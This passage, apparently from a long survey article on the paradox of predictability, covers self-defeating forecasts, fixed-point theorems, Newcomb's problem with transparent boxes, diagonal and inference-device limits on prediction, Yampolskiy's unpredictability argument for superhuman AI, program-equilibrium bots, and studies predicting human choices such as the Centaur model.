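The argument depends on whether a forecast reaches the agent, not on where the forecaster is, so it doesn't need an observer outside the universe. Nobody has said clearly what such an observer could do, and Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, concedes that this is probably a good reason to drop the idea. A technician in the next room who knows which button the observer will press can forecast the lamp perfectly, provided nobody passes her forecast to the circuit. Even the observer pressing the button may privately know the right answer, but Rummens notes that it cannot reveal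 that answer without making it false.

Victor Gijsbers thinks that neither the announcement nor the observer's place in the world is essential to the paradox. According to Takács, Gijsbers rejects the assumption that some procedure always produces the right forecast. A device that can run the procedure itself can work out the forecast and do the opposite. Gijsbers argues from Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem that even an outsider using that procedure would fail. Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's own example is technically correct, but replies that nothing is undecidable in other examples of the paradox. The lamp seems to be one of these, since anyone who knows which button goes down can work out the colour.

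Ismael rejects the premise that the observer knows the state of the world. In Newton's physics, a list of past events doesn't determine what happens next unless the list is complete, because one more body somewhere could exert a force that changes the result. An observer could add to the list forever without learning that it was complete. In relativity, the observer also has the problem of Mary's starlight, because some influences on the lamp cannot reach the observer by 11:59.

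Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), objects that the observer could correctly guess that its list is complete. It would then have the true state and the true laws, and it could calculate correctly, but its forecast of the lamp would still be wrong. Missing information also seems a poor explanation because forecasting a lamp in a closed laboratory hardly ever requires information about distant stars. An observer who knew everything relevant about the lamp would still fail, while a colleague who knew less but kept silent would succeed. Ismael's second explanation, that the announcement is one of the causes of the event it forecasts, fits this better.

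Dorst prefers to say that the observer must be wrong about the laws. On the Humean view, laws of nature summarise everything that ever happens and don't cause any of it. Everything that happens includes the observer's announcement and the lamp's response, so if the observer uses its supposed laws to calculate "red" and the lamp then shows blue, the observer was wrong about the laws. On the rival view, the laws already exist and govern events. Dorst finds it mysterious that an observer could then be unable to guess them correctly just because there is a lamp in its future.

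Dorst admits that this solution works only if the future doesn't exist yet, since otherwise the complete summary would already be there to guess. Dorst also admits that this view of time seems to conflict with relativity. The conflict between the premises may have no deeper explanation, Dorst accepts, and the claim is only that an explanation would be worth having, just as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true.

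Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, denies that the paradox shows anything about determinism. He imagines a row of five dominoes that will topple one after another, and a heavy block that can go in either of two slots, only one of which lets it hold up the last domino. Someone has to forecast what the last domino will do by placing the block. They must put it in the supporting slot to forecast that the domino will fall, and in the other slot to forecast that it will stand. Without the word "forecast", the task is to make the domino fall while the block holds it up, or stand without support. Nobody can do either, because the dominoes follow their laws so reliably.

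Syrakos's diagnosis is the most convincing, and it can also deal with the lucky guess. If an observer guesses the true state and laws and correctly calculates "red", the observer won't go on to press the red button of a working lamp. The observer's finger may slip, or the circuit may fail. Ismael compares such accidents to the banana peel that a time traveller slips on when he tries to kill his grandfather, and she finds it suspicious that a deterministic theory should need them. But the theory doesn't have to rule out any starting state. Every starting state leads to some history, and none of those histories contains a correct announcement to a working lamp.

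### When an announced forecast can be right

Most agents don't respond to forecasts by doing the opposite. Let f(p) be what happens after a forecaster announces p. The announcement is correct only if

f(p) = p

Mathematicians call a value with this property a fixed point of f. If there are only two possible outcomes, 0 and 1, an agent can respond in four ways:

| Agent's response | After hearing "0" | After hearing "1" | Correct announcements |
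|---|---|---|---|
| Always does 0 | 0 | 0 | "0" |
| Always does 1 | 1 | 1 | "1" |
| Does what it hears | 0 | 1 | Both |
| Does the opposite | 1 | 0 | None |

Of the functions from {0, 1} to itself, only negation has no fixed point. If 0 stands for blue and 1 for red, the lamp follows f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, so either announcement would be wrong.

Forecasts of quantities are different, because under fairly mild conditions at least one public forecast will still be correct after everyone has reacted to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved this in 1954 for forecasts of things like prices, and Herbert Simon proved it the same year for election polls. Many people had suspected that the public's reaction would always make a published forecast wrong.

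For a single share or probability the proof takes a few lines. Suppose that p and f(p) both lie between 0 and 1, and that f is continuous, so the outcome never jumps when the announcement changes slightly. Let

g(p) = f(p) − p

At p = 0, g is zero or more, because f(0) cannot be below 0. At p = 1, g is zero or less, because f(1) cannot be above 1. A continuous function that goes from one side of zero to the other must equal zero at some point, and there f(p) = p.

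Take an invented election in which a candidate would get 60% of the vote if everyone expected a tie. Some voters feel sorry for whoever is behind, so for every point above 50% that a poll announces for her, she loses a quarter of a point:

f(p) = 0.60 − 0.25 × (p − 0.50)

If the pollster announces 60%, she gets 57.5%, and the poll is wrong. Setting f(p) equal to p gives 1.25p = 0.725, so p = 0.58. If the pollster announces 58%, she loses two points and gets exactly 58%.

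Sometimes more than one prediction would come true if announced. Suppose a newspaper forecasts what share of a bank's customers will withdraw their money this week. If it forecasts a share p, the share who withdraw is 3p² − 2p³. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would each come true. A newspaper that knew this would be deciding whether the bank survived when it chose which forecast to publish.

The conditions of the theorem matter. In another of Syrakos's examples, someone holds a pencil one metre above the floor and has to forecast what a running timer will show when it lands. He announces the forecast by holding the pencil for that number of seconds before he lets go. The fall takes about 0.45 seconds, so

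f(p) = p + 0.45

which never equals p. The response is continuous, but the forecast has no upper limit, and the proof needs one.

A correct announcement can also be impossible if the response to it changes abruptly. Suppose the observer announces a probability p that the red bulb will light, and the lamp lights blue if p is 50% or more and red if it is less. The chance of red drops from 1 to 0 when p reaches 50%, and it never equals p. If the lamp instead lights red with probability 1 − p, the response is continuous and an announcement of 50% is correct. But a prediction that is always 50% doesn't help the observer decide how to fill the boxes.

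The theorem therefore applies better to electorates than to individuals. A single voter may switch sides when a poll passes some level, but the total across thousands of voters with different thresholds changes almost smoothly. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a correct announcement exists. To find it, the pollster would have to know how people will react to every figure it might publish.

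### Hidden forecasts and transparent boxes

These results don't limit forecasts that the agent never learns. Ismael notes that the observer has no difficulty predicting the lamp when somebody else supplies the announcement. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box hides the forecast, so a chooser who wants to defy the predictor doesn't know which choice would do so.

The predictor has to keep the forecast secret, and Rummens warns that anyone who acts on a forecast may reveal it. A million dollars in $100 notes weighs about ten kilograms, so the chooser could learn the forecast by lifting the box. Someone who knows himself very well might also work out the forecast without any leak, as Scriven's avoider does.

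If both boxes are transparent, the predictor announces its forecast by filling the large box or leaving it empty. The chooser can then have a different response to each sight:

| If the large box is full, takes | If the large box is empty, takes | Forecasts that would be correct | Chooser gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | "One box" | $1,000,000 |
| Both | Both | "Both" | $1,000 |
| One box | Both | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
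| Both | One box | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

The chooser in the bottom row behaves like the lamp. No predictor can be right about him, however well it knows him. A coin toss is right half the time about someone who cannot see the result, but it is never right about him. If a share c of the population behaves like this, the predictor's overall accuracy cannot exceed 1 − c. Anyone who assumes a 99% accurate predictor with transparent boxes is therefore also assuming that at most one chooser in a hundred behaves this way.

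That may not be a demanding assumption, because defiance costs money. An agent who sees the million may take both boxes simply because he wants another $1,000. But a contrary chooser must also take only the large box when he sees that it is empty, giving up $1,000 just to prove the predictor wrong. The predictor still has power over him, since it knows that he will take both boxes if it fills the large one and leave with nothing if it doesn't.

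Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the difficulty by changing what the predictor forecasts. In their transparent version, the predictor puts in the million only if it expects that the agent would take one box on seeing both full. The contrary chooser would take both, so he finds the large box empty. He can take only the empty box in protest, but that doesn't make the forecast false, because it was about what he would do if the box were full. The driver in the hitchhiker problem makes the same kind of forecast when she predicts whether the hitchhiker would pay if she took him to the city. He can prove her wrong only if she takes him there and he then refuses to pay.

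### Predicting one's own decision

An agent who predicts their own actions always learns of the prediction. Takács uses MacKay's clockwork brain to argue that self-prediction is therefore impossible. In the example, Peter reads on a monitor what his own brain will decide. Reading the prediction changes his brain, which makes the prediction out of date, and the same happens with any new prediction he reads.

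The argument proves less than that, because a change in Peter's brain doesn't have to change his decision. If the monitor shows that he will choose chocolate over liver, he will probably still choose chocolate. The forecast is then a fixed point, meaning that it stays true after he sees it. Self-prediction fails only when there is no fixed point, for instance because Peter is determined to prove the monitor wrong.

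Ismael thinks a decision is a kind of prediction that makes itself true. She compares it to asking a machine what answer it is about to display. Whatever it displays is correct, so the facts don't force any particular answer. Someone who asks herself "What will I decide?" is in the same position. Any answer she settles on will be true, so she is free to pick the one whose consequences she likes best.

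Levi drew a stronger conclusion, summed up in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". He held that while someone is deciding between options, she cannot assign any probability to choosing one of them, even an intermediate one such as 0.7. One argument for this, which Wolfgang Spohn also gave, assumes that the bets a person would accept reveal her probabilities. Suppose Ann is deciding whether to go to a concert, which is worth $2 more to her than staying at home. Someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she goes. She should buy it at any price below $10, because she can then go and keep the difference. For a bet that pays $10 if she stays at home, she should pay any price below $8, because the profit would more than make up for missing the concert. If these prices measured her probabilities, she would be 100% sure of going and 80% sure of staying at home. The prices depend on what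 the options are worth to her, so they don't show what she expects to do.

Levi and Spohn also argued that such probabilities would be pointless. Ann needs to know what would happen if she went and if she stayed, and the probability that she will go does not help her compare the two.

Włodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that neither argument shows that an agent can't predict her own action while deliberating about it. Offering Ann a bet changes her reasons for going, so the bet doesn't accurately measure how likely she thought she was to go, but she could still have had a belief about it. And an agent can hold a belief even if it is useless for her decision.

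James Joyce agreed in the same year that Levi had relied on a faulty way of measuring belief. He added that people need beliefs about their own decisions to act on them, since Ann cannot settle on going without coming to believe that she will go. Like Ismael, he regards these beliefs as self-fulfilling, which explains why they look strange beside ordinary forecasts. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) rejects the main arguments for Levi's thesis one by one and argues that people can rationally assign probabilities to their options while deliberating.

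The replies seem right. Someone who has quit smoking four times and is deciding whether to try again has good evidence about what she will do, and ignoring it would not make her freer. But she shouldn't treat it as settling what she will do, because her decision will be new evidence.

Levi used his thesis against causal decision theory (CDT), which he thought required agents to predict their own acts. Suppose a chooser facing Newcomb's boxes is 90% sure she will take both, and R is 0.9. She should then think the opaque box has an 18% chance of being full, because 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If Levi is right, she cannot assign this probability while she is still deciding. Joyce answers that CDT doesn't require her to assign it, and in Newcomb's problem CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the probability is.

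## Predicting an agent more capable than the predictor

A predictor that keeps its forecast secret can still fail if the agent does more calculating than the predictor can follow. This was true of Lewis and Richardson's avoider when he had three million steps and the predictor had two million. Computer scientists have proved several theorems about contests like this, but the results are much narrower than the claim people sometimes cite them to support, that nobody can predict a reasoning agent.

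### No program predicts every program

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, adapts the proof to decisions. His "decider" is a program that receives a yes-or-no question and answers yes, answers no, or never answers.

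Suppose that one program, Forecast, could predict every decider. Given any decider and any question, it always finishes, and it correctly reports "yes", "no" or "never". The text of a program is only a string of symbols, so it can be the input to another program, or even to itself. Someone could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program p and follows these steps:

1. Run Forecast to find out what p answers when its input is its own text.
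2. If the forecast is "yes", answer "no".
3. If the forecast is "no" or "never", answer "yes".

When Contrary is given its own text, it answers no if Forecast reports that it will answer yes, and yes if Forecast reports anything else. Forecast is wrong either way, but we assumed that it is never wrong, so a program like Forecast cannot exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, and a table shows why. Each row is a program and each column is the text of one:

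| | Text of A | Text of B | Text of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | yes | no | never |
| Program B | no | no | yes |
| Program C | yes | yes | never |
| Contrary | no | yes | yes |

Contrary changes every entry on the diagonal that starts at the top left, so it differs from A in the first column, from B in the second and from C in the third. If the table includes every program, Contrary differs from all of them and so can't be a program. But Contrary would be a program if Forecast were one, so Forecast can't be a program either.

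Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, describe Contrary as an agent who learns the prediction about herself and falsifies it. Unlike the lamp, she doesn't need anyone to announce the forecast, because she has her own copy of the forecaster. They also suggest that free will comes from something outside physics. The proof doesn't support this, since a version of Contrary built around any real, fallible forecaster would be ordinary code on an ordinary computer.

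Real agents also have deadlines. Suppose an agent must answer within T steps, and silence counts as "no". A forecaster can then predict any agent by running it for T steps. But no general method can always finish within T steps. If Forecast could, then Contrary could too, since swapping "yes" and "no" takes almost no time, and Contrary would falsify Forecast as before. Lloyd takes this argument from a 1965 paper by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. Computer scientists call the result the time hierarchy theorem, and it implies that some computations have no large shortcut. Lloyd thinks this is why people feel free, since they usually can't find out what they will decide any faster than by deciding.

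### A limit that doesn't depend on speed

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), David Wolpert, who wrote with Benford about Newcomb's problem, proved a different limit that no amount of computing power can remove. His *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives a simpler version.

Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. For each history u, X(u) gives the device's setup, including the question it faces, and Y(u) gives its answer, yes or no. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for each value γ that Γ can take, some setup x guarantees a correct answer:

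in every history u with X(u) = x, Y(u) is "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = γ

For example, if Γ is the state of the sky at noon, the device needs one setup that always correctly answers "Will it be cloudy?" and another that always correctly answers "Will it be clear?"

The definition is generous, since it counts even answers that are right by accident. Even so, every device has something it cannot infer, because a question can be about the device's own answer. *Laplace's Demon* (2014), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, gives the example of asking a device whether it will not answer yes to this very question. Yes and no are both wrong. This would be true even if the universe were finite and free of chaos and the device could send signals faster than light.

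Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot infer each other if each can be set up in any way, regardless of the other's setup. Suppose Bob is asked whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right if their answers match and Alice is right if they differ, so exactly one of them is right, whatever they know about each other. If Bob is right 90% of the time, Alice is right 10%.

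If an agent and a predictor model each other, the theorem implies that they can't both be infallible about the other's conclusions, but it allows one of them to be. A Newcomb predictor also doesn't have to answer questions about its own answers, because it only has to forecast how many boxes someone will take. Wolpert wrote in 2007 that his results prove Laplace wrong only "in a limited sense".

### One agent and one question

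These theorems rule out a forecaster that is right about everything. In a decision problem, the predictor only has to be right about one agent facing one question, which may be easy. A program that counts to a trillion and then returns 42 takes a while to run, but anyone who reads it can see at once what it will return. A program a thousand pages long may be no harder to predict, if every route through it ends in the same instruction. For any single agent and question, some trivial program gives the right forecast, since it only has to print "yes", "no" or "never". The difficulty is knowing which of these programs to use, and the halting theorem doesn't show that this is hard in any given case.

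Lloyd overstates his result when he writes that anyone forecasting our decisions must do, on average, at least as much computation as we do. He proves only that a general method must sometimes take longer than the agent, which doesn't support his claim about the average. He also grants that a forecaster who is allowed some mistakes can use a series of methods, each of which fails less often than the last.

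His own lunch orders are a counterexample. For years he and his wife went to Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he spent a long time over the menu and then always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. Until he chose, he felt that anything was possible. His wife knew exactly what he would order, presumably without simulating his brain.

A stronger claim about typical agents would need a different theorem, which Krumm and Müller (2021) look for in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*. They start from Stephen Wolfram's idea that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what they will do without working through nearly every step. They conjecture that a computer able to reproduce the output of any program must, for most programs, run something close to a step-by-step copy. They could not prove this, and much of their paper is about how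 to state it precisely.

Even if the conjecture is true, it is about reproducing everything a program does, while a Newcomb predictor needs only one fact about the chooser. Krumm and Müller point out that astronomers can forecast the orbit of a gas planet from Kepler's laws without following its molecules. They also accept a simulation that runs in a safe and correctly works out what a man named John will cook for breakfast, even if it finishes after he has eaten. The delay doesn't matter for their question, which is whether John is the source of his decision, but a Newcomb predictor has to finish before it fills the box.

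Aaronson gives a simpler reply to the computational arguments. Even if Bob can't predict himself, Alice can predict him with only slightly more computing power than he has. If n is the length of the input, a program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate every program that takes n² steps. These formulas describe how the work grows for extremely long inputs, so the tiny difference in the exponents doesn't measure how much extra computation a prediction takes on a real machine. But the simulation result means that the time hierarchy theorem gives little support to the claim that Alice needs much more computing power than Bob. Alice can also seal her forecast in an envelope and let Bob open it after he has acted, which proves to him that she knew what he would do without giving him a chance to defy her.

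All this assumes that Alice has the faster computer. If Bob can do a million steps for each of hers, she can't run a copy of him in time and has to predict his actions some other way.

### Foreseeing the win without the moves

People routinely predict the success of others who are more skilled than they are. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their moves apart, so he would guess the same next move for both of them, but he expects Kasparov to win. Likewise, a passenger in a strange city may be unable to predict any of the turns a friend will take on the way to the airport, but can be confident of arriving there.

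A chess player weaker than Garry Kasparov will sometimes be wrong about what Kasparov will do. Anyone who could predict his move in every position, in time to use the prediction, could make the same moves and play as well as he does.

A forecaster who is a weaker player than a champion must sometimes be wrong about the champion's moves, but the errors may be rare. If the forecaster has a 95% chance of being right about each move, independently of the others, the chance of being right about all 40 moves of a game is 0.95^40, or about 13%. One wrong guess can lose the game, so the forecaster could be a far weaker player than the champion and still predict any one move with 95% accuracy. Single-move accuracy is what matters for a Newcomb predictor, which has only one choice to forecast.

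Yudkowsky can forecast that Kasparov will win only if he knows what Kasparov wants and how strong he is compared with his opponent. The forecast would fail if Kasparov were playing a child and had decided to lose. A commenter on his post contrasts chess with pinball. If you know the odds of every bounce, you can work out that the ball will end up in the bottom hole. But you can't work out that Kasparov will win if all you have is your own odds for each of his moves. A computer that picked its moves at random according to a weak player's odds for Kasparov's moves would eventually make a terrible one, even if the odds were well calibrated. The weak player expects Kasparov to win because he knows that Kasparov chooses his moves in order to win, which the odds don't include.

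It takes less knowledge still to forecast that Kasparov will keep to the rules:

| Forecast | What the forecaster has to know |
|---|---|
| Every move Kasparov will make | Chess, as well as Kasparov does |
| Kasparov will beat Mr. G | That Kasparov wants to win and is the stronger player |
| Kasparov won't move a rook diagonally | The rules, and that he will obey them |

The driver in the desert only has to predict whether the hitchhiker will pay her $1,000, and she can do that without following the rest of his thinking. Newcomb's predictor has to predict which of only two acts the chooser will take, and the main arguments for each are short. If it knows that the chooser follows CDT, it can predict two-boxing however brilliant the chooser is.

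Greater ability makes an agent harder to predict when it lets the agent find an option that the predictor never considered. A very clever hitchhiker might find a way to honour the exact words of his promise without paying, so the driver could correctly judge him to be honest and still be wrong to expect her fare.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility proof

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of an AI system smarter than any person, even knowing its final goals. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself and would therefore be as smart as the system. This contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter than any person.

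The argument does not account for people who use machines. Someone with a copy of a chess program and a faster computer can learn each of the program's moves in advance and play them, even if she plays chess badly on her own. We could treat the person and the computer as one very capable player, but then there is no contradiction, because the definition compared the system only with people. A person might also forecast a decision correctly but too late to make it herself. If we exclude such cases, the argument leads to the same conclusion as the chess example, that a less capable forecaster will get some decisions wrong.

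Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance, and with the usual prizes in Newcomb's problem, a predictor needs little more than that. His proof is about predicting every decision and sets no upper limit on R for a single decision.

Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an agent's ability to surprise a predictor is proportional to the gap in intelligence between them. This doesn't seem right, because a beginner can predict a champion's move perfectly when only one move is legal. Conversely, he quotes the website Arbital's point that an AI less competent than a human overall could still use strategies that people don't foresee, because it searches among possibilities that humans find hard to handle.

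Yampolskiy's examples of unpredictable systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, fit Yudkowsky's account. Deep Blue's developers didn't know which moves it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a dissenter. Bostrom thought that people might foresee a good deal about a world run by superintelligent systems from the values their creators meant to give them. That would work only if the creators succeeded.

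### Proof instead of simulation

A weak predictor that can read an agent's code may be able to prove what the agent will do without running it. The clearest examples come from games between programs.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Let each get $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays $1 more whatever the other player does, so two players who choose independently will both defect. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens if each player instead submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program before it chooses. Consider this one:

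*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit this program, both get $2. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. Each program predicts the other correctly just by comparing their texts, but an extra space in one of them prevents cooperation.

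Running the other program depends less on exactly how its code is written, but two programs that each begin by running the other will never finish. Mihaly Barasz and several colleagues described a way around this in 2014. Their program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No such proof exists for a program that always defects, so FairBot defects against it.

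What does FairBot do against another FairBot? Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and it looks as though neither could get started. A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 settles the matter. Suppose that a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" for some statement X. Then the system can prove X. Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate:

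1. If there is a proof of X, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates. Both will then cooperate, so X will be true.
2. Step 1 follows from the text of the two programs, so the formal system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove X.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof, and both cooperate.

The two programs don't have to have identical code, as long as the system can prove what each of them does. The argument as given sets no limit on how long they search, but Andrew Critch showed in 2016 that a version of it works for programs with a large enough finite limit.

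Caspar Oesterheld proposed a method that needs less computation in 2019. His program cooperates with some small probability, for example 5%, without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two of these programs play each other, each simulation contains another, but on average the chain ends after 20 programs. The last one cooperates and all the others copy it. A program that always defects would get $3 from this opponent 5% of the time and $1 otherwise. That averages $1.10, less than the $2 it would get by cooperating. In 2025 Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Vincent Conitzer published an extension that also works in games with three or more players.

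Proof is useful to a weak predictor because the effort it takes depends on the part of the code that settles the question. Suppose a program can do enormous calculations, but its first instruction on receiving a taxi bill is to pay and stop. A reader who finds that instruction and checks that nothing else overrides it knows that the program will pay the driver, even if the rest of the program is far beyond the reader's understanding.

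### The agent that simulates its predictor

In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's greater ability harms it, and Vladimir Slepnev published it the following year. The predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent, so it bases its forecast on a general understanding of how the agent decides. The agent can simulate the predictor in full before choosing, so it knows whether the opaque box contains the million.

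Suppose the agent treats the prediction as a settled fact and takes whatever then pays more. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the simulation shows, so the agent takes both. The agent also takes both under EDT, because it already knows what is in the box and its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents.

The predictor can go through this reasoning too. Without simulating anything, it can prove in a few lines that such an agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent with too little computing power to run the simulation would have taken one box. If the predictor had foreseen this, that agent would have got $1,000,000, so the ability to find out the prediction cost the more powerful agent $999,000.

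The agent can avoid the loss by adopting a rule beforehand to take only the opaque box, whatever its simulation shows. The predictor proves from this rule that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box. The agent must then leave the $1,000 behind even though it knows the million is there. If a later part of its program would reverse this decision, a competent predictor will notice and leave the box empty.

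The predictor must also be able to tell that the agent will take only one box. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if it can prove that the agent will one-box, and it has time only for short proofs. An agent that would reach that decision after a month of intricate reasoning will find the box empty and can get at most $1,000. Following a short rule that the predictor can check would therefore earn it at least $999,000 more.

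In other games, the agent would benefit from being harder to predict. If Bob wins a dollar from Alice whenever their answers match, and she wins one from him whenever they differ, she will lose every round once he can predict her. A capable agent that expects to play both kinds of game would do best to make its rule about the boxes easy to check and keep the rest of its reasoning private.

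## How well people's choices are predicted today

A predictor can copy a program or prove something from its code, but nobody can do either with a person, so forecasters have to use people's past choices, their answers to questions or recordings of their brains. Researchers have tried all three, and their forecasts usually beat guessing by a modest margin. That can be enough, but only if the margin comes from the right kind of information.

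### Beating the commonest answer

Suppose people choose between two acts, and a share q of them, at least half, choose the more common one. A forecaster that always names the common act is right about a share q of people but is useless, like the one that always predicted "two boxes". Now take a forecaster that is right about a share A of everyone. Let R1 be its accuracy about people who choose the common act, and R2 its accuracy about the rest:

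A = q × R1 + (1 − q) × R2

Solving this for R2 gives

R1 + R2 − 1 = [(A − q) + (2q − 1)(1 − R1)] / (1 − q)

The left-hand side is the quantity that has to exceed K/M, and it is the same whichever act we number first. Since q is at least one half, the term with (2q − 1) cannot be negative, so

R1 + R2 − 1 ≥ (A − q) / (1 − q)

If 60% of people choose the common act, a forecaster that is right about more than 60.04% of them is useful with the usual prizes. With a large prize only ten times the small one, anything over 64% is enough. Any real gain over the commonest answer will therefore usually do. (A forecaster can also be useful without such a gain, as the one that was right nine times in ten about each group was.)

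In most studies of human choice, much of the accuracy comes from knowing the situation. In Newcomb's problem, everyone faces the same boxes, so that knowledge can only help a forecaster estimate q. The gain is harder to get because the forecaster needs to know something about the person to tell one-boxers from two-boxers.

### Choosing between two slot machines

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, pooled data from 1,392 people who had played 169,376 short games. In each game, a participant plays two slot machines with different, unknown average payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four plays. The participant then gets either one or six free choices, and the forecaster has to predict the first.

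| Forecaster | One free choice | First of six free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Standard model, fitted to each participant | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Neural networks, not told who is choosing | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Neural networks, told who is choosing | 81.9% | 75.9% |

The network figures are averages over several designs. Most of the accuracy comes from the situation, since people tend to pick the machine that has paid better so far. Knowing who was choosing added less than one percentage point in the first column and less than three in the second.

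People were harder to forecast when they had six choices left. That makes sense, because a player who will choose again can profit from trying the machine that looks worse, and choosing somewhat at random is a cheap way to try things. The standard model has a term for this. If v is how much better machine a looks than machine b, in points, then

probability of choosing a = 1 / (1 + e^(−v/η))

where η is the "decision noise". When machine a looks ten points better, the player picks it 88% of the time if η is 5 and 73% of the time if η is 10. A forecaster that knows only v cannot be right more often than that. Luo and colleagues found that η was higher when six choices remained.

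But η absorbs everything the model leaves out, including patterns that a better model might find. The researchers looked for such patterns with neural networks, which fitted the choices considerably better than the standard model, but the gap between the two kinds of game stayed at about six points. The gap was already there in each participant's first game, so experience with the task didn't create it. Information carried over from earlier games didn't remove it. Within the longer games, choices became easier to predict as fewer plays remained.

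This is good evidence that the extra variability isn't just a pattern in the choices and rewards that simple models miss, but it doesn't show that the variability is irreducibly random. The networks had no data on where people were looking, whether they were fidgeting or how bored they were, and any of these might determine a choice. If a participant secretly chose by the digits of pi, none of the networks could predict the choices, but a forecaster who knew the trick would always be right. Luo and colleagues accept that the remaining gap doesn't establish irreducible randomness, so the title of their paper is stronger than their results support.

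### One model for many experiments

The standard model of slot-machine choices can't forecast choices in other experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to build a model that could forecast choices in any experiment that can be described in words. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made over ten million choices, and further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on the transcripts to create Centaur. They used data from 90% of the participants for training and tested the model on the other 10%.

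They scored each forecast by the probability that the model had assigned to what the person actually did. Their score is the average of −ln(p) over all choices, so e^(−score) is a typical value of p. Converted in this way, their main results are:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Models built for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
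| A familiar game with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines, after training on two or on more than three | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training | 19% | 15% | none available |

The rows aren't comparable because the experiments offer different numbers of options. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. In another test, Centaur took the place of participants who had to predict how other people would play economic games, and it was right 64% of the time. The result for logical reasoning is much weaker, since a typical probability of 19% is about what blind guessing among five answers would give.

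In these tests Centaur forecast each choice from a transcript of everything the person had already done in the session. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues argue in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) that this makes forecasting look easier than it is. If someone plays 100 rounds and switches machines once, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 rounds after the first and misses only the round with the switch.

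To test whether Centaur did more than follow the record of a person's earlier choices, Namazova and colleagues let it play by itself and fed its own choices back to it. In a game where the better machine became the worse one halfway through, Centaur never switched machines in some runs. Luo and colleagues later studied a slot-machine game in which Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did. When Centaur played the game itself, however, the number of choices left didn't affect its play the way it affected people's. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in a similar simulation, but they measured average reward and preference for the unfamiliar machine, while Luo and colleagues measured the effect of the remaining choices, so both results may be right.

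A Newcomb predictor has to forecast only one choice, so it doesn't need a model that can play whole games. But it has no record of the chooser facing these boxes before, so accuracy scores that depend on such a record will be higher than the predictor's own accuracy.

Researchers disagree about how much Centaur depends on the record. Several critics reported that it kept much of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the participant's past choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on similar models they had trained. They replaced what participants had seen, and the feedback they had received, with generic placeholders. The models lost about three quarters of their gains from training and performed worse than chance, so past choices alone don't explain their success.

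Oh and Gobet also found that model size made little difference on experiments in the training set. With suitable training settings, a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) predicted new participants' choices as well as their rebuilt 70-billion-parameter version of Centaur. Eight of their models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, assigned typical probabilities of 58% to 60% to people's choices. On eighteen experiments outside the training set, these probabilities ranged from 36% to 45%, and the larger models did better. The similar results on familiar experiments may mean that the models had learned nearly everything predictable in them and the rest was noise. Oh and Gobet note that this way of training may instead miss some patterns.

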